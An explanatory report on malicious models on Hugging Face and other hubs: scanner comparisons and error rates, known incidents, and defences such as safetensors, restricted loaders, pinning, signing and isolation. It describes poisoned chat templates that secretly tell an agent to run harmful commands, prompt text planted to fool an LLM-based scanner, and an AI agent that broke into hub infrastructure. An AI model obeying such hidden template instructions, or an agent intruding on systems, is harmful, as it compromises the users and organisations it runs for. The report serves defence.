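Such an attack would also be hard to recognize afterwards. The agent's log would contain the harmful command, but often not the hidden instruction, because the model server adds it after the agent has sent the conversation. An investigator might blame a mistake by the model, or a malicious web page the agent had read, and not check the template.

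## How well does scanning by the hub catch malicious models?

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows a warning when one finds a problem. The scanners are good at recognizing crude payloads in pickle files. But most of their alerts are false alarms, and the scanners are poorly suited to finding malicious chat templates or malicious behavior trained into the weights. In the best-known incidents, researchers outside the company found the malicious files.

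### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the publisher saves a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A badge beside the file shows the result, usually within a few minutes. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed.

Five scanners contribute results:

| Scanner | In use since | What it reads | What it looks for |
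|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco | Before October 2024 | Every public file | Known malware and, more recently, risky pickle and PyTorch files |
| Hugging Face's pickle import check | Before October 2024 | Pickle files, including older PyTorch weights | Imports of dangerous functions |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | October 2024 | Files in public repositories | Pickle, Keras and other exploits |
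| JFrog's scanner | March 2025 | Model files and their settings files | Embedded code that does something harmful |
| VirusTotal | October 2025 | Model files, datasets and related files | Anything that many antivirus engines recognize |

The import check uses PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face built with Microsoft. It reads a pickle's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. The hub displays this list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries. Hugging Face describes the check as "not 100% foolproof" and says it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

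The same page's statement that ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits is out of date. Cisco has since updated ClamAV to recognize dangerous code in common model formats and now scans every public file on the hub. Cisco's announcement is undated but probably comes from around August 2025, because it gives the hub's size as nearly 1.9 million models, about the number that Longpre and colleagues counted that month.

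Guardian also draws on reports from bounty hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's scanner is documented as covering the widest range of formats of the five. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the company's own product can read, including pickle, PyTorch, two TensorFlow formats and GGUF.

The newest addition, VirusTotal, runs files through dozens of antivirus programs and collects their verdicts. VirusTotal (2025) presents this as a way for people to see the risks before they download a file, but it helps only those who open the file's page.

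### A warning, not a block

When a scanner marks any file in a repository as unsafe, Hugging Face displays a message on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file, but users can still download it. The advice works for careless publishers, but an attacker who uploaded the file on purpose has no reason to follow it.

The warning message may appear only on the hub's web pages. In an early investigation, Protect AI found that the hub gave no warning when a program downloaded and loaded a flagged model, and that the banners on web pages appeared inconsistently. The current documentation still describes only a message for people viewing the page, so an automated download of a flagged file would probably go through as usual.

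Hugging Face staff can disable a repository to prevent downloads, as they did with the fake Privacy Filter. This decision is separate from scanning, and in the published cases it usually followed an outside report. Companies can buy automatic blocking. JFrog, for example, sells a proxy that connects a company's computers to the hub and blocks models it classifies as high-risk.

Little is public about scanning at other hubs. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) names one scanner, Gentel, at OpenCSG, a smaller hub. Gentel's code is closed, so outsiders can't inspect its rules as they can with PickleScan. Google's Model Garden goes further than Hugging Face in one respect, since it refuses to deploy models whose authors have disappeared. That check concerns who owns the name and doesn't examine the file's contents.

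### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

The simplest scanners check the functions a pickle imports against a list of forbidden ones. This is fast and catches obvious cases, such as a file that imports Python's function for running system commands.

Such a list can never be complete, because a pickle can call any function on the machine that loads it. Python comes with many functions that can run code directly or indirectly, and each library a user installs may add more. Pradhan and colleagues refer to more than a hundred modules in Python's public package index that can run code. An attacker needs only one dangerous function that isn't on the list. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at the security company Checkmarx found several dangerous functions missing from PickleScan's list. Hugging Face can add each one when somebody reports it, but that doesn't help catch others that are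 still missing.

Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, takes the opposite approach of listing the functions that a pickle may use and flagging everything else. By default it permits only a handful of Python's basic building blocks, such as sets and true-or-false values. It therefore flags nearly every real model, because they also need functions from PyTorch, NumPy or another library to rebuild their weights.

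A longer list of allowed functions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people keep writing new libraries with their own ways of rebuilding objects. PickleBall, a loader that permits only approved functions, still refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. If the maintainers approve more functions, an attacker may be able to use one of them.

PickleScan combines a list of safe functions with a list of dangerous ones, and treats functions on neither list as unknown. These unknown functions probably cause most of the "caution" labels on the hub.

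### Looking at what the code does

Both kinds of list match functions by name, which is why `getattr` causes so many false alarms. Many YOLO models call it to fetch the part of the model that processes images, but a scanner that checks only names gives them the same result as a file that calls it to reach a dangerous function.

JFrog illustrates the problem with a test file that somebody uploaded as THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl ("FP" stands for false positive). Hugging Face's scanners at the time marked it as unsafe because it contained a harmless `getattr` call of this kind.

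To tell malicious uses of a function from harmless ones, a scanner has to follow the data through the code, as Zhao and colleagues' MalHug did. JFrog's scanner extracts the code from a model, turns it back into readable form if necessary, and checks what each suspicious function receives and returns. Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner because code inside model weights is "not always malicious", according to its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

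The same method can reveal a threat that a simpler check understates. Existing scanners labeled any Keras model with a Lambda layer "suspicious" without reading the layer's code. In March 2025, according to JFrog, more than 28,000 models on the hub had that label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. Another model, whose Lambda layer ran a command to open the calculator on a Windows computer, had the same label, so a user who had learned to ignore the label would have ignored it on that model too.

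A scanner can also load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. ModelTracer, a research tool, watches a program's requests to the operating system, such as to start another program. Pradhan and colleagues report that it found 14 malicious models among 12,793. Because this kind of scanner observes behavior, it doesn't have to judge a model by the names of the functions it calls.

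Running a model in isolation shows only what happens in that one run. The infostealer behind the fake Privacy Filter worked only on Windows, for example, so a Linux test machine would not have recorded the theft. Running models is also slower than reading their files, and the isolation has to hold because the code may be malicious.

Attackers can also design files to escape inspection. Pradhan and colleagues report that their test files evaded ten scanners and four model hubs to varying degrees, and that the most successful type got past the scanners 63% of the time.

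### DITTO's approach

The best published comparison of error rates is by Qin and colleagues, who tested three existing scanners against their own, DITTO, using only pickle files.

DITTO calls the same loading function a user would, so the software that normally opens the model also locates the pickle inside it. Just before the pickle would run, DITTO intercepts it and works through the instructions itself. It carries out the routine ones, but when an instruction would import, call or alter something outside a list of safe objects, DITTO records it and puts a placeholder on the stack. Later instructions can refer to the placeholder, so DITTO can connect an import with how the file uses it.

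A complete record for an average model has almost 3,000 steps. DITTO removes the steps unrelated to the suspicious ones, which leaves about 400. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, then classifies the remaining steps as ordinary model loading or an attack.

In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two. The first imported `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and the second passed it text the attacker had written. In a YOLO11 file, the language model classified the file as harmless because `getattr` was only fetching part of the model.

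### How often were the scanners wrong?

The test set contained 1,051 files, 959 harmless and 92 malicious. Most of the files came from Hugging Face. They included 685 pickle files from popular repositories for which the hub had no valid scan result, and the 21 popular files that the hub had labeled "unsafe". Another 336 came from the collection Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall. Qin and colleagues built nine of the malicious files to test known or suspected weaknesses in scanners.

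| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms among harmless files it scanned | Malicious files flagged, out of 92 | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (mostly forbidden functions) | 79.3% | 4.9% | 76 | 0.2 seconds |
| PickleScan (both lists) | 98.3% | 28.7% | 85 | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling (allowed functions) | 98.9% | 99.5% | 82 | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 92 | 4.2 seconds |

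The fourth column, calculated from the published rates, counts a file as a miss if the scanner could not read it. PickleScan has a miss rate of 0% in the paper because it flagged every malicious file it scanned, but it failed to scan seven malicious files. A user who relied on it would have received no alert for those seven.

Fickling flagged 82 malicious files but also almost every harmless one, so its alerts hardly help tell the two apart. ModelScan had the fewest false alarms of the three older tools but could not read a fifth of the files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught more malicious files than ModelScan but also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

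DITTO's results are much better, though they probably overstate how well it works. The team that built the scanner also chose the test, and the 92 malicious files in it represent attacks that researchers already knew about. The sample is also small enough that a scanner that misses about 3% of malicious files could still catch all 92. The results also depend on the language model DITTO uses. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did something harmless such as printing a message.

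Over three runs, DITTO produced 20 false alarms. In seven, the language model correctly explained why the file was harmless but still classed it as malicious. In the other 13, it had too little information for a confident classification. An attacker could also put text in a pickle to convince the language model that the code is safe. Such text did not mislead DITTO in the one case that Qin and colleagues describe, but they call that testing preliminary.

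DITTO should be fast enough for a hub to use. It takes 4.2 seconds per file, so one laptop could take about eleven hours to check all 9,544 pickle files that the team found in a year's worth of popular new repositories.

### What the labels on the hub are worth

Hugging Face labels files "unsafe" much less often than PickleScan's 28.7% false-alarm rate in this test might suggest. In Qin and colleagues' survey of popular repositories, only 21 of the scanned files, or 0.24%, had that label, and about a third were marked "caution". The researchers seem to have counted PickleScan's warnings about unfamiliar functions as alarms, whereas the hub mostly shows these warnings as "caution".

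The false-alarm rate a user experiences depends on which labels they act on. Avoiding every file marked "caution" rules out a third of the popular pickle models, while avoiding only "unsafe" files rules out very few. Qin and colleagues examined the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files in this sample by hand and found nothing malicious, so the label was wrong every time. Most of the files were fine-tuned YOLO models.

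In March 2025, JFrog judged that more than 96% of all the models Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of a pickle scan were false alarms. JFrog was announcing a competing scanner, so it had an interest in a high figure, but the hand inspection of the 21 popular files produced a similar result.

In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the publisher CIRCL asks how to contest the warning on its model for rating the severity of software flaws. Someone unsure of the procedure refers CIRCL to the documentation on pickle scanning, which gives an email address for people who think a file is unsafe but doesn't explain how to contest a warning.

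Of the 9,544 pickle files in the survey, 685 (about 7%) had no valid scan result. One of them, from IBM's Granite family, had 2.6 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in these files, but users had no scan result to go by and could easily mistake a missing badge for a clean one.

### Why most alerts are false

As the earlier example of a hub with a million models showed, even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. The real hub is larger, and malicious models may be rarer there. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* reports that Düzgün's scan in November 2026 covered 3.27 million public repositories. If one in 100,000 is malicious, the low end of the range estimated earlier, there are about 33 malicious repositories. A scanner that catches 95% of them finds about 31, but if it also flags 1% of the harmless repositories, it raises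 about 32,700 false alarms.

The table repeats this calculation with the rates Qin and colleagues measured, and with a higher share of malicious repositories. It treats each repository as a single file.

| Scanner | Malicious share | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 32,700 | 1 in 1,050 |
| PickleScan, as measured | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 938,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
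| DITTO, as measured | 1 in 100,000 | 33 | 22,900 | 1 in 700 |
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 40 in 100,000 | 1,243 | 32,700 | 1 in 27 |

The last row uses the high end of the earlier range. It comes closest to JFrog's finding that fewer than one in 25 "unsafe" labels was correct. That may be a coincidence, because the hub's real false-alarm rate for that label is probably well below 1%.

These figures overstate how many false alarms a pickle scanner would raise, because it has nothing to flag in a repository without pickles. If only 9.3% of repositories contained them, as in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular new repositories, DITTO would raise about 2,100 false alarms across the hub. If all 33 malicious repositories used pickle, one alert in 66 would then be real. A small team could check 2,100 alerts by hand, but not 938,000.

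At the lowest malicious share, a scanner that catches 95% of malicious repositories would have to flag no more than about one harmless repository in 105,000 for half of its alerts to be real. No scanner in the comparison has a false-positive rate near that low. An alert is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect a file more closely, because automatically blocking every flagged file would cut users off from thousands of good models.

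False alarms are much easier to handle for a company that scans only the models it uses. If it uses 200 models, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about two harmless ones. Any given alert is still unlikely to be real, but somebody can read the reports in an afternoon.

### Who found the known cases?

The scanners also missed publicly known attacks, which makes their false alarms harder to accept. The table shows what the hub's scan reported in each case, where known.

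| Case | What the hub's scan showed | Who found it | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI, February 2025 | PickleScan could not scan the files properly | ReversingLabs | – |
| lqc_model, March 2026 | "No issue", or still in the queue | An independent researcher | Three days |
| anthfu's six repositories, April–May 2026 | – | HiddenLayer | About two weeks |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | – | HiddenLayer and a Reddit user | At least 18 hours |
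| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | No warning on the most downloaded one | Pluto Security | – |
| Mir2k's two GGUF models, November 2026 | – | Düzgün | About two weeks |
| The ARTEX agent's models, November 2026 | No warning on the second one | JFrog | Less than a day for the first |
| 3,501 Spaces for game cheats, November 2026 | – | JFrog | Probably a few days |
| TrustBastion, malware for Android phones | – | Bitdefender | Under a month |

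When the researcher found the lqc_model file, every scanner had either cleared it or not finished scanning it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The repository had been public for three days by then, although Hugging Face says a scan can take a few minutes. The file was a plain pickle with a reverse shell, the kind that the hub's scanners should be best at catching.

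The attacker uploaded the Mir2k models on 14 and 16 November with the hidden Windows program already attached, according to HeadTopics' summary of a Gigazine report. The program could therefore be inspected for about two weeks before Hugging Face removed the models, although for most of that time the repository contained no instructions to run it.

Two of the cases did not involve malicious models. The Spaces for game cheats were web pages that led visitors to GitHub and then to an outside website that hosted the malware. Fadilpašić reports that JFrog traced them to 175 accounts and that the attackers created new pages in waves, apparently expecting each batch to last only a couple of days. Since the malware was not on Hugging Face, a scanner that read every file there could still have missed it.

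TrustBastion was a fake antivirus app that prompted users to install an update, then downloaded the malicious update from a Hugging Face repository. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*, citing Bitdefender, reports more than 6,000 saved changes to the repository in under a month, or more than eight an hour. Each change would have triggered a new scan. After the repository was gone, the same malware reappeared in another under the name Premium Club.

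Outsiders found every case in the table, but the hub's scanners may catch others that go unreported. Security companies publish what they discover themselves, and if a scan flags a crude payload and Hugging Face removes it the same day, there may be no public report. The table therefore can't give a detection rate. It does show that malicious files can stay public for days or weeks, sometimes with a clean scan result beside them.

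### What scanning stops and what gets through

Scanning works best against ordinary payloads in pickle files. Most attackers that researchers have caught used well-known functions and made little effort to hide them. In Qin and colleagues' test, PickleScan flagged all 85 malicious files that it could read. Antivirus engines should also recognize familiar Windows malware uploaded unchanged. These checks force attackers to do more work, and probably deter or expose many of the least skilled ones.

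Scanning is less effective when the harmful part is not in the repository at the time of the scan. The fake Privacy Filter's script fetched its command from an outside website, so a change to that command would not have triggered a new scan. JFrog also found a model that the hub had marked as safe even though loading it also loaded a second, malicious model.

Python files are harder to assess than pickles because they are supposed to contain code. A quick-start script that downloads a file and runs it might be an installer or an attack. ClamAV and VirusTotal can recognize known malware in such a script, but they may miss new malware. VirusTotal is developing a tool that uses language models to explain what code does. This could help, but VirusTotal gives no error rates for it.

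JFrog's scanner checks GGUF files for code that could run when somebody uses the model. A chat template can also carry a harmful instruction that is just text, such as one to begin every answer with a command, and a scanner can detect the harm only by interpreting what the text means. Düzgün has released GGUF Radar, a free tool that looks for suspicious instructions in templates and hidden programs in model files without running the model. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, it can also save a cleaned copy with the original weights. The tool came out of the investigation that found the five malicious GGUF models, so it should detect those, but there are no published tests on other attacks.

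The hub's file scanners are unlikely to find behavior trained into a model's weights, though JFrog's does look for architectural backdoors in ONNX files.

Even a correct alert can come too late. A model with a million downloads a month receives about 23 a minute, so if a scan takes five minutes, programs will request the poisoned revision more than a hundred times before the result appears. Most of those requests may be repeat checks by the same machines, but any machine that loads the file unsafely in that time will already have run the payload. Unless Hugging Face has changed how it treats programs, the downloads will continue after the warning appears, until somebody disables the repository or the publisher restores the clean file.

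## What limits the damage when a scan misses?

A payload that a scanner misses does harm only if it runs, and the amount of harm depends on what it can reach. Safer formats and loaders can stop it from running. Pinning and signing can keep an altered file off the machine, and isolation can limit what a running payload can access. Some of these controls are much more widely used than others. Hubs can also remove a malicious repository, but that does little for people who already have the files.

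### Safer formats

Safetensors stops every payload that depends on pickle, and publishers of new models mostly use it or another safe format. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes it as the default for many leading models, with built-in support in Transformers and vLLM. Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Pickle's overall share has probably not fallen that far, because the second figure excludes older repositories, which are the most likely to contain pickles. The two figures also suggest that few people convert old models to safer formats.

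Those old models are still widely used. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites figures showing that monthly downloads of repositories with pickles rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The number of popular repositories of all kinds grew even faster in Kellas and colleagues' samples, from 2,296 to 16,661, so pickle's share could have fallen even though its use grew.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors, much lower than the other counts. The figures are hard to reconcile unless this one covers the whole hub, where small and abandoned repositories far outnumber popular ones.

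Publishers who use safetensors sometimes also include a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle of the training settings. A program that only runs the model doesn't need to open that file, but a person exploring the repository might. Safetensors also doesn't protect against attacks through remote code, chat templates, installation scripts or backdoors in the weights.

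### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

For models available only as pickles, the main protection is PyTorch's restricted loader, which programs turn on with the `weights_only` option. It lets a file import only a short list of functions, mostly PyTorch's own. It has been the default since version 2.6, so developers get it even if they don't know it exists. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* attributes low adoption of the option to compatibility problems, but the new default should have raised its use considerably among people who keep PyTorch updated.

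The restricted loader still refuses files in some popular repositories. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a file the loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Someone who needs such a model has to add functions to the loader's list of allowed functions or turn the restriction off.

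Some libraries turn off PyTorch's restricted loader for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this inside its own loading function because its models need functions that the restricted loader doesn't allow. A developer who calls Flair's loading function gets unrestricted pickle loading even with the newest PyTorch, and nothing in the developer's own code shows it.

The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw (CVE-2025-32434). In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only` turned on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. Developers who had turned the option on in an older version had less protection than they thought, and they still do if they haven't upgraded.

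Protections in other libraries vary. Keras added a safe mode in version 2.13 that refuses Lambda layers, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), though a program can turn it off. Scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler machine learning, still documents pickle and its variants as ways to save models, which by design can run any code when a file is loaded.

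### How PickleBall decides what to allow

PyTorch's single allowlist is too short for some libraries, but lengthening it for everyone would give attackers more permitted code to exploit. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, instead creates a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

PickleBall starts with the Python class that the finished model should belong to, such as Flair's class for labeling words. If the class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall allows the file to import and call that function, then examines the types of data the function takes. If the class has none, PickleBall allows the file to import the class, then examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It repeats this for every new type until none are left. This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Ultralytics'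 YOLO11 models, the lists had 1,816 and 61 entries.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains unusual leftovers from training.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

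| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models loaded or passed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Both loaders stopped every malicious model, while both scanners missed some. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four libraries, and it could not load any model from those libraries. The 62.3% figure therefore depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose, so the 15.4% refusal rate among popular repositories is a better guide to everyday use.

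Of the 51 harmless models PickleBall refused, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent names, since some files use a shorter name for a component than the library does. Qin and colleagues point instead to the models' use of customized or risky functions such as `getattr`. If names are the main problem, better engineering could prevent many of these refusals.

The perfect result against malicious models covers attacks researchers already knew about. An attacker who studied a library's list of permitted functions might find a harmful way to combine them. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

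Building a list took a median of 14 seconds and loading a model took about 2% longer, so speed is not an obstacle. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. They suggest that library makers generate a new list with each release, though there is no public sign that the makers of any major library do so yet.

### Pinning and private copies

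Pinning a model to a specific commit protects against changes made after a developer chooses it. If an attacker uploads a new revision with a stolen token, pinned programs keep requesting the old one. If an attacker takes over the namespace, the new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails. This is much better than a silent infection, but a developer in a hurry might remove the pin to clear the error.

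A pin preserves whatever the chosen revision contains, including a hidden payload such as the trojan in the Mir2k models. Pins also block fixes, so someone has to review newer revisions periodically and move the pin.

Few projects pin the models they use to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that 47 of them (12%) named a model version. Some of those named a version tag rather than a commit, and a publisher can move a tag, so probably fewer than 12% were actually protected. Companies may be stricter in their private code. The 12% figure is close to the 10% assumed in the earlier estimate of how far a poisoned model spreads, and using it instead would lower that estimate from 450 infected machines to 440.

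Companies can also keep their own copy of each model they approve and have their programs load it from the company's server, so that a deletion, takeover or break-in at the hub doesn't affect them. A private copy keeps any malicious code already in the model, just as a pin does, but the company can scan and clean up in one place. The protection from changes at the hub is lost if the server automatically fetches the newest revision. There are no public figures on how many companies keep such copies or how they update them.

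### Retiring old names

A hub could end namespace takeovers for everyone, including people who don't pin, by never letting a stranger reuse an old address. A new owner could still register the publisher's name, but could not create a repository at any address that once held a public model. This would take almost no resources to run, since the hub would only need to keep a list of old addresses.

GitHub does this for its more popular projects. Hugging Face has not published a clear rule. After notifying Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the core problem remained for anyone who downloads models by name alone. Google's daily check for orphaned models protects only customers of its own platform.

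The drawback of retiring addresses is that a publisher who deletes an account by mistake would need help to restore its models at their old addresses. Hugging Face's staff already handle name disputes by hand, and these requests should be rare enough to handle the same way. Retiring addresses would not prevent attacks that use stolen tokens, because the thief uses the publisher's current name.

### What a signature proves

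To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. A user can then recompute the hashes and check that they match the list and that the right person signed it. The leading tool for this comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of the tool, which Sigstore built with NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. The publisher signs with an ordinary online identity, and the user has to state which identity they expect.

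Checking signatures would expose an attacker who took over a namespace, or who changed a model after breaking into the hub or stealing an upload token, because the attacker would still lack the publisher's signing identity. It would not expose a malicious model signed by its own publisher. The person behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have validly signed every file, and only a user who knew to expect OpenAI's identity would have noticed the difference.

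A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only the weights left attackers free to change templates and settings. Signing the entire release would have prevented the attack in the paper, but the paper describes full signing as rare on open hubs.

GGUF files create a further gap in signing, because the developer who trained the model usually signs the full-size weights while someone else makes the compressed version that people run. That person's signature shows who made the file but not that it came from the original weights. The only independent check is to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

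*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether an outsider could reproduce the conversion for 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. This requires the original weights, the compression recipe, any calibration data and details of the conversion software. The source material was available for 148 repositories, but none of the 198 fully recorded the software details, partly because GGUF has no field for them, so none passed.

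Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common compressed format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. Converters could therefore make most files checkable by recording a little more. But an exact match would show only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, so a backdoor in the original weights would also be in the verified copy.

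NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), and Red Hat sells software that can check signatures before a model server starts. Operators have to set up these checks themselves. OpenSSF lists a June 2025 talk by a Google employee about using Sigstore's tool on Kaggle, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved the guidance in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A signature gives protection only if a program checks it, and none of this shows that an ordinary download from Hugging Face includes that check.

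### Containing a payload that runs

Isolation limits the damage even when nobody has recognized the payload. A team can load an unfamiliar model in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or customer data and cannot reach other machines. The malicious code may still run, but it has little to steal.

How well this works depends on what an intruder can reach. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that the July 2026 intruders at Hugging Face took over one server and then collected cloud credentials. If that server had held fewer credentials, the intruders would have had access to fewer other systems.

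A model that seems harmless when tested in an isolated environment may still be unsafe. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the infostealer checked for virtual machines and other signs of analysis. Malware often stops when it detects them, so a tester might see nothing wrong and then move the files to an ordinary computer, losing the protection of isolation.

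Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to a thief. A stolen token that lasts an hour is useless the next day, but a payload can use it immediately, and a trojan that stays on the machine can steal each replacement. Narrow permissions help in those cases as well. If a training job's token can only read one repository, a thief can't use it to poison the company's other models.

Limits on outgoing connections can stop a payload from opening a reverse shell, downloading more malware or sending out stolen data. Many model servers need no internet access once they have the model. But ThreatRoundup reports that the ARTEX agent's fake Llama model sent its stolen data to Hugging Face, so a list of approved websites that included Hugging Face would not have stopped it. It is safer to download models on one machine and load them on another with no internet access.

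Containment also limits what a poisoned template can do through an agent. If the agent works in an empty container, a hidden instruction to run a command can damage only that container. Containment can't stop a model from giving false answers or adding a harmful line to code that a developer later publishes. No survey shows how many teams isolate models in any of these ways.

### What removal reaches

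When Hugging Face disables a repository, new downloads stop. That matters most for a popular model early in an attack, when thousands of machines may not have requested it yet. In the ARTEX case, Hugging Face acted on the day of the upload.

Removing a model from a hub doesn't delete files that people have already downloaded, so the payload can survive in caches, container images, private copies and derived models. Attackers can also upload the same files again under another account, as they did with the fake Qwen2 models.

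Removal from one hub doesn't affect the others, either. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that one of the poisoned GGUF models was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled all five. The article relies on Düzgün's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Each hub decides for itself what to remove, and no known system makes a removal on one hub trigger a check on the rest.

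The model's name can also stay in software for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%), about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They usually added models and rarely took old ones out. A model removed from a hub may therefore remain in the code as an unused option that fails only when somebody selects it, or that works again if an attacker takes over the model's address.

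A team that hears about a malicious model may still struggle to find out whether its own software uses that model. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, 58.9% of projects mentioned their models only in source code, and 21.2% listed all of them in a settings file or in documentation. Teams can usually find a program's libraries in a standard file, but they may have to search the code by hand for models.

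### Does any hub warn people who already downloaded?

No hub is publicly known to have contacted past downloaders of a malicious model. After the major cases of 2026, the advice to downloaders came from the researchers who had found the malware, so people who didn't see their posts may still not know they downloaded it. Düzgün told anyone who had downloaded one of the five GGUF models to scan their files and check their computers for traces of the trojan. HiddenLayer told victims of the fake Privacy Filter to wipe their machines.

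A hub could have sent private warnings, but with thousands of recorded downloads, some recipient would probably have mentioned one in public.

Hugging Face could reach at least some of the people affected, because many programs send an access token with each request, which links the download to an account. But anyone can download a public model without logging in, and for those requests the hub has only a network address. The detailed logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers don't solve this problem, because they replace accounts with codes and because the publisher of a malicious model is often the attacker.

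A hub could also warn people without identifying them by publishing the hashes of files it had confirmed as malicious. The loading library could then refuse any cached file on the list. This would reach forgotten servers and anonymous users as long as they ran an updated library. It would miss derived models, and an attacker could evade it by changing one byte of a file, but it would work against the exact files people had already stored.

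### Who should be responsible?

The argument for making hubs responsible is that they can protect everyone with one decision. Only a hub can retire an old address, disable a repository or see which accounts downloaded it. It can also act before millions of developers learn about a risk. Few projects voluntarily pin their models, and there is little sign of provenance checks in real code.

There are good reasons to limit what hubs are required to do about malicious models. Scanners raise so many false alarms that a hub required to block every flagged file would remove mostly harmless models. Strict rules at Hugging Face could also push attackers toward hubs with weaker ones. And a hub's operators don't know whether a model will run on a student's laptop or on a server full of medical records.

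That last point is the best argument for making users responsible. They decide which credentials a machine holds and what it can connect to, and nobody else can isolate that machine for them. But it makes little sense to expect each user to inspect a pickle file or notice that a publisher's account has changed hands, since most lack the time and many lack the skill.

Library makers are in a better position than users to prevent unsafe loading, which mattered far more than pinning in the earlier estimate of reach. A safer default can reduce unsafe loading without users doing anything but upgrading. Flair's case shows that another library can undo the default, so the makers of specialized libraries share the responsibility. They know which functions their models need and could supply a short list of them.

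The strongest case is therefore for giving each duty to whoever can carry it out for the most people. Hubs should retire old addresses, remove confirmed malware and warn those who downloaded it. Library makers should refuse unknown code by default, and users should limit what their machines can reach.

Chat templates don't fit neatly into this division. Hugging Face decided that poisoned templates were not a vulnerability in its system, and the programs that run models work correctly when they apply a template. Users rarely see the text a template adds. The makers of those programs could show users when a template adds instructions or differs from the original developer's version, and hubs could display the same comparison before anyone downloads the file.
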